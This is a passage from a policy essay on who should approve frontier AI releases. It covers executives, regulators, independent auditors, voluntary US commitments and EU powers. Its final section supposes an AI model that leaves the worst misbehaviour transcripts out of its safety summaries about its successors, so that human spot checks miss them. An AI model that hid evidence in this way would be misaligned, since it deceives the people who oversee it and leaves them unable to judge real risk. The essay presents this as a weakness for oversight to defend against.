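| Regulators | Often short of specialists | No profit from a launch, but open to political pressure | Strong if the law gives them access | To courts and elected governments | Often slow |

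Evaluators are the best people to estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail, but they have no special claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. Giving them the final decision could also make their estimates less reliable, because everyone who wanted a launch would have a reason to pressure them.

Executives can choose between a delay, a better filter and a shorter list of users, and carry out their choice. Their main weakness as decision-makers is that the company keeps much of the gain from a release and bears only part of the harm. Suppose a release earns the company 10 if the model is safe and does 100 of harm if it is dangerous, of which the company would bear 20 through lawsuits and lost customers. The company should release the model when the chance of danger is below 33% if it counts only its own losses, but below about 9% if it counts everyone's.

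Regulators can err in the other direction. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful model might count the benefit as 1 instead of 10, which lowers the cut-off to about 1%. Many safe and useful models would then go unreleased, and the people they would have helped might never find out.

For most releases, executives are probably the right people to make the decision, within limits that they did not set alone. The case for an outside veto gets stronger as more of the possible harm falls on people outside the company. If a bad release would mainly annoy customers, the company has a reason to be careful because those customers can leave. But if a release contributed to a pandemic, the people harmed could not opt out, and no company could pay for the damage.

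### What auditors could add

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check developers' safety claims, using deep and secure access to private information. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because some details should stay confidential and most readers could not interpret them. The auditors would see how a company trains its models, read its governance records and interview its staff. This would let them check whether a chief executive had seen a safety group's objection before a launch, which testing the model could not show.

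The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline. For the most advanced developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, in which auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a company determined to hide a bad result might still succeed.

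Payment is another weak point, because a company can replace an auditor who brings bad news. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI already limit the independence of their outside testers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for testing or insurance organisations that could gain from more auditing, but the comparison with financial auditing is fair.

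An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that a model is safe without internet access would lapse when the developer added a web browser.

These auditors would verify and report but would not approve releases. Executives could still release a model after a bad audit unless a law, a contract or their own board stopped them. Timing also limits an auditor's influence. When Anthropic holds a full external review, it sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will usually have approved the report. Anthropic says it will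 try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would give them a second opinion before they decide.

### What governments can do now

In the United States, six AI companies have agreed to accept some outside scrutiny. In September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

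On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord "nonbinding", though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. A deadline should speed up hiring, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing an undemanding auditor, and hiring an auditor does not in itself give that auditor a say over releases.

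The US government also has some access to models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. The government can already stop some releases without an AI safety law, but export controls were designed to keep technology from foreign rivals and provide no standard for weighing safety results.

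The European Union has clearer legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Developers still decide whether to release a model, but the Commission can intervene if it thinks they decided badly.

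The law can also change who is responsible inside a company. The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but the chief executive has the final say on deployment, according to Appendix B of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The framework leaves open what would happen if the Irish board disagreed.

Some members of the US Congress want the government to decide whether a model can be released. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both proposals and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, but none of the three was law in early December 2026.

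Requiring approval before release shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A government that can only withdraw a model must find grounds to do so, perhaps after the harm has started. If a developer needs approval first, unresolved doubt delays the release. But review also delays every safe model. Suppose each review takes 30 days and one model in 50 is dangerous. The other 49 wait a total of about four years for each dangerous model the regulator might catch. That delay could be worthwhile for models that might help start a pandemic and excessive for models whose worst likely failure is bad advice on spreadsheets, so an approval law should apply only above a high capability threshold.

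### Should AI systems summarise the evidence about their successors?

Whoever decides will need help reading all the evidence, and AI models can read tens of thousands of transcripts when people can't. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-written summaries to tell auditors about material too sensitive to share directly. But Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems widely used inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate evidence about their successors' safety. Once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, Anthropic calls for very high standards of evidence and careful thought about whether the key evidence is suspect.

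Human spot checks would catch only crude manipulation. Suppose a model summarises 54,000 transcripts and leaves out the 5% that contain serious misbehaviour. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If the model hides only the five worst transcripts, the chance falls to about 1%.

Developers could have a model from another company search the same records, or plant known examples of misbehaviour to check whether the summary includes them, though a capable model might detect the planted ones. AI summaries are useful for finding problems that people would have missed, but they are much weaker evidence that no problems remain. A decision-maker should not rely on one to accept a risk for other people.
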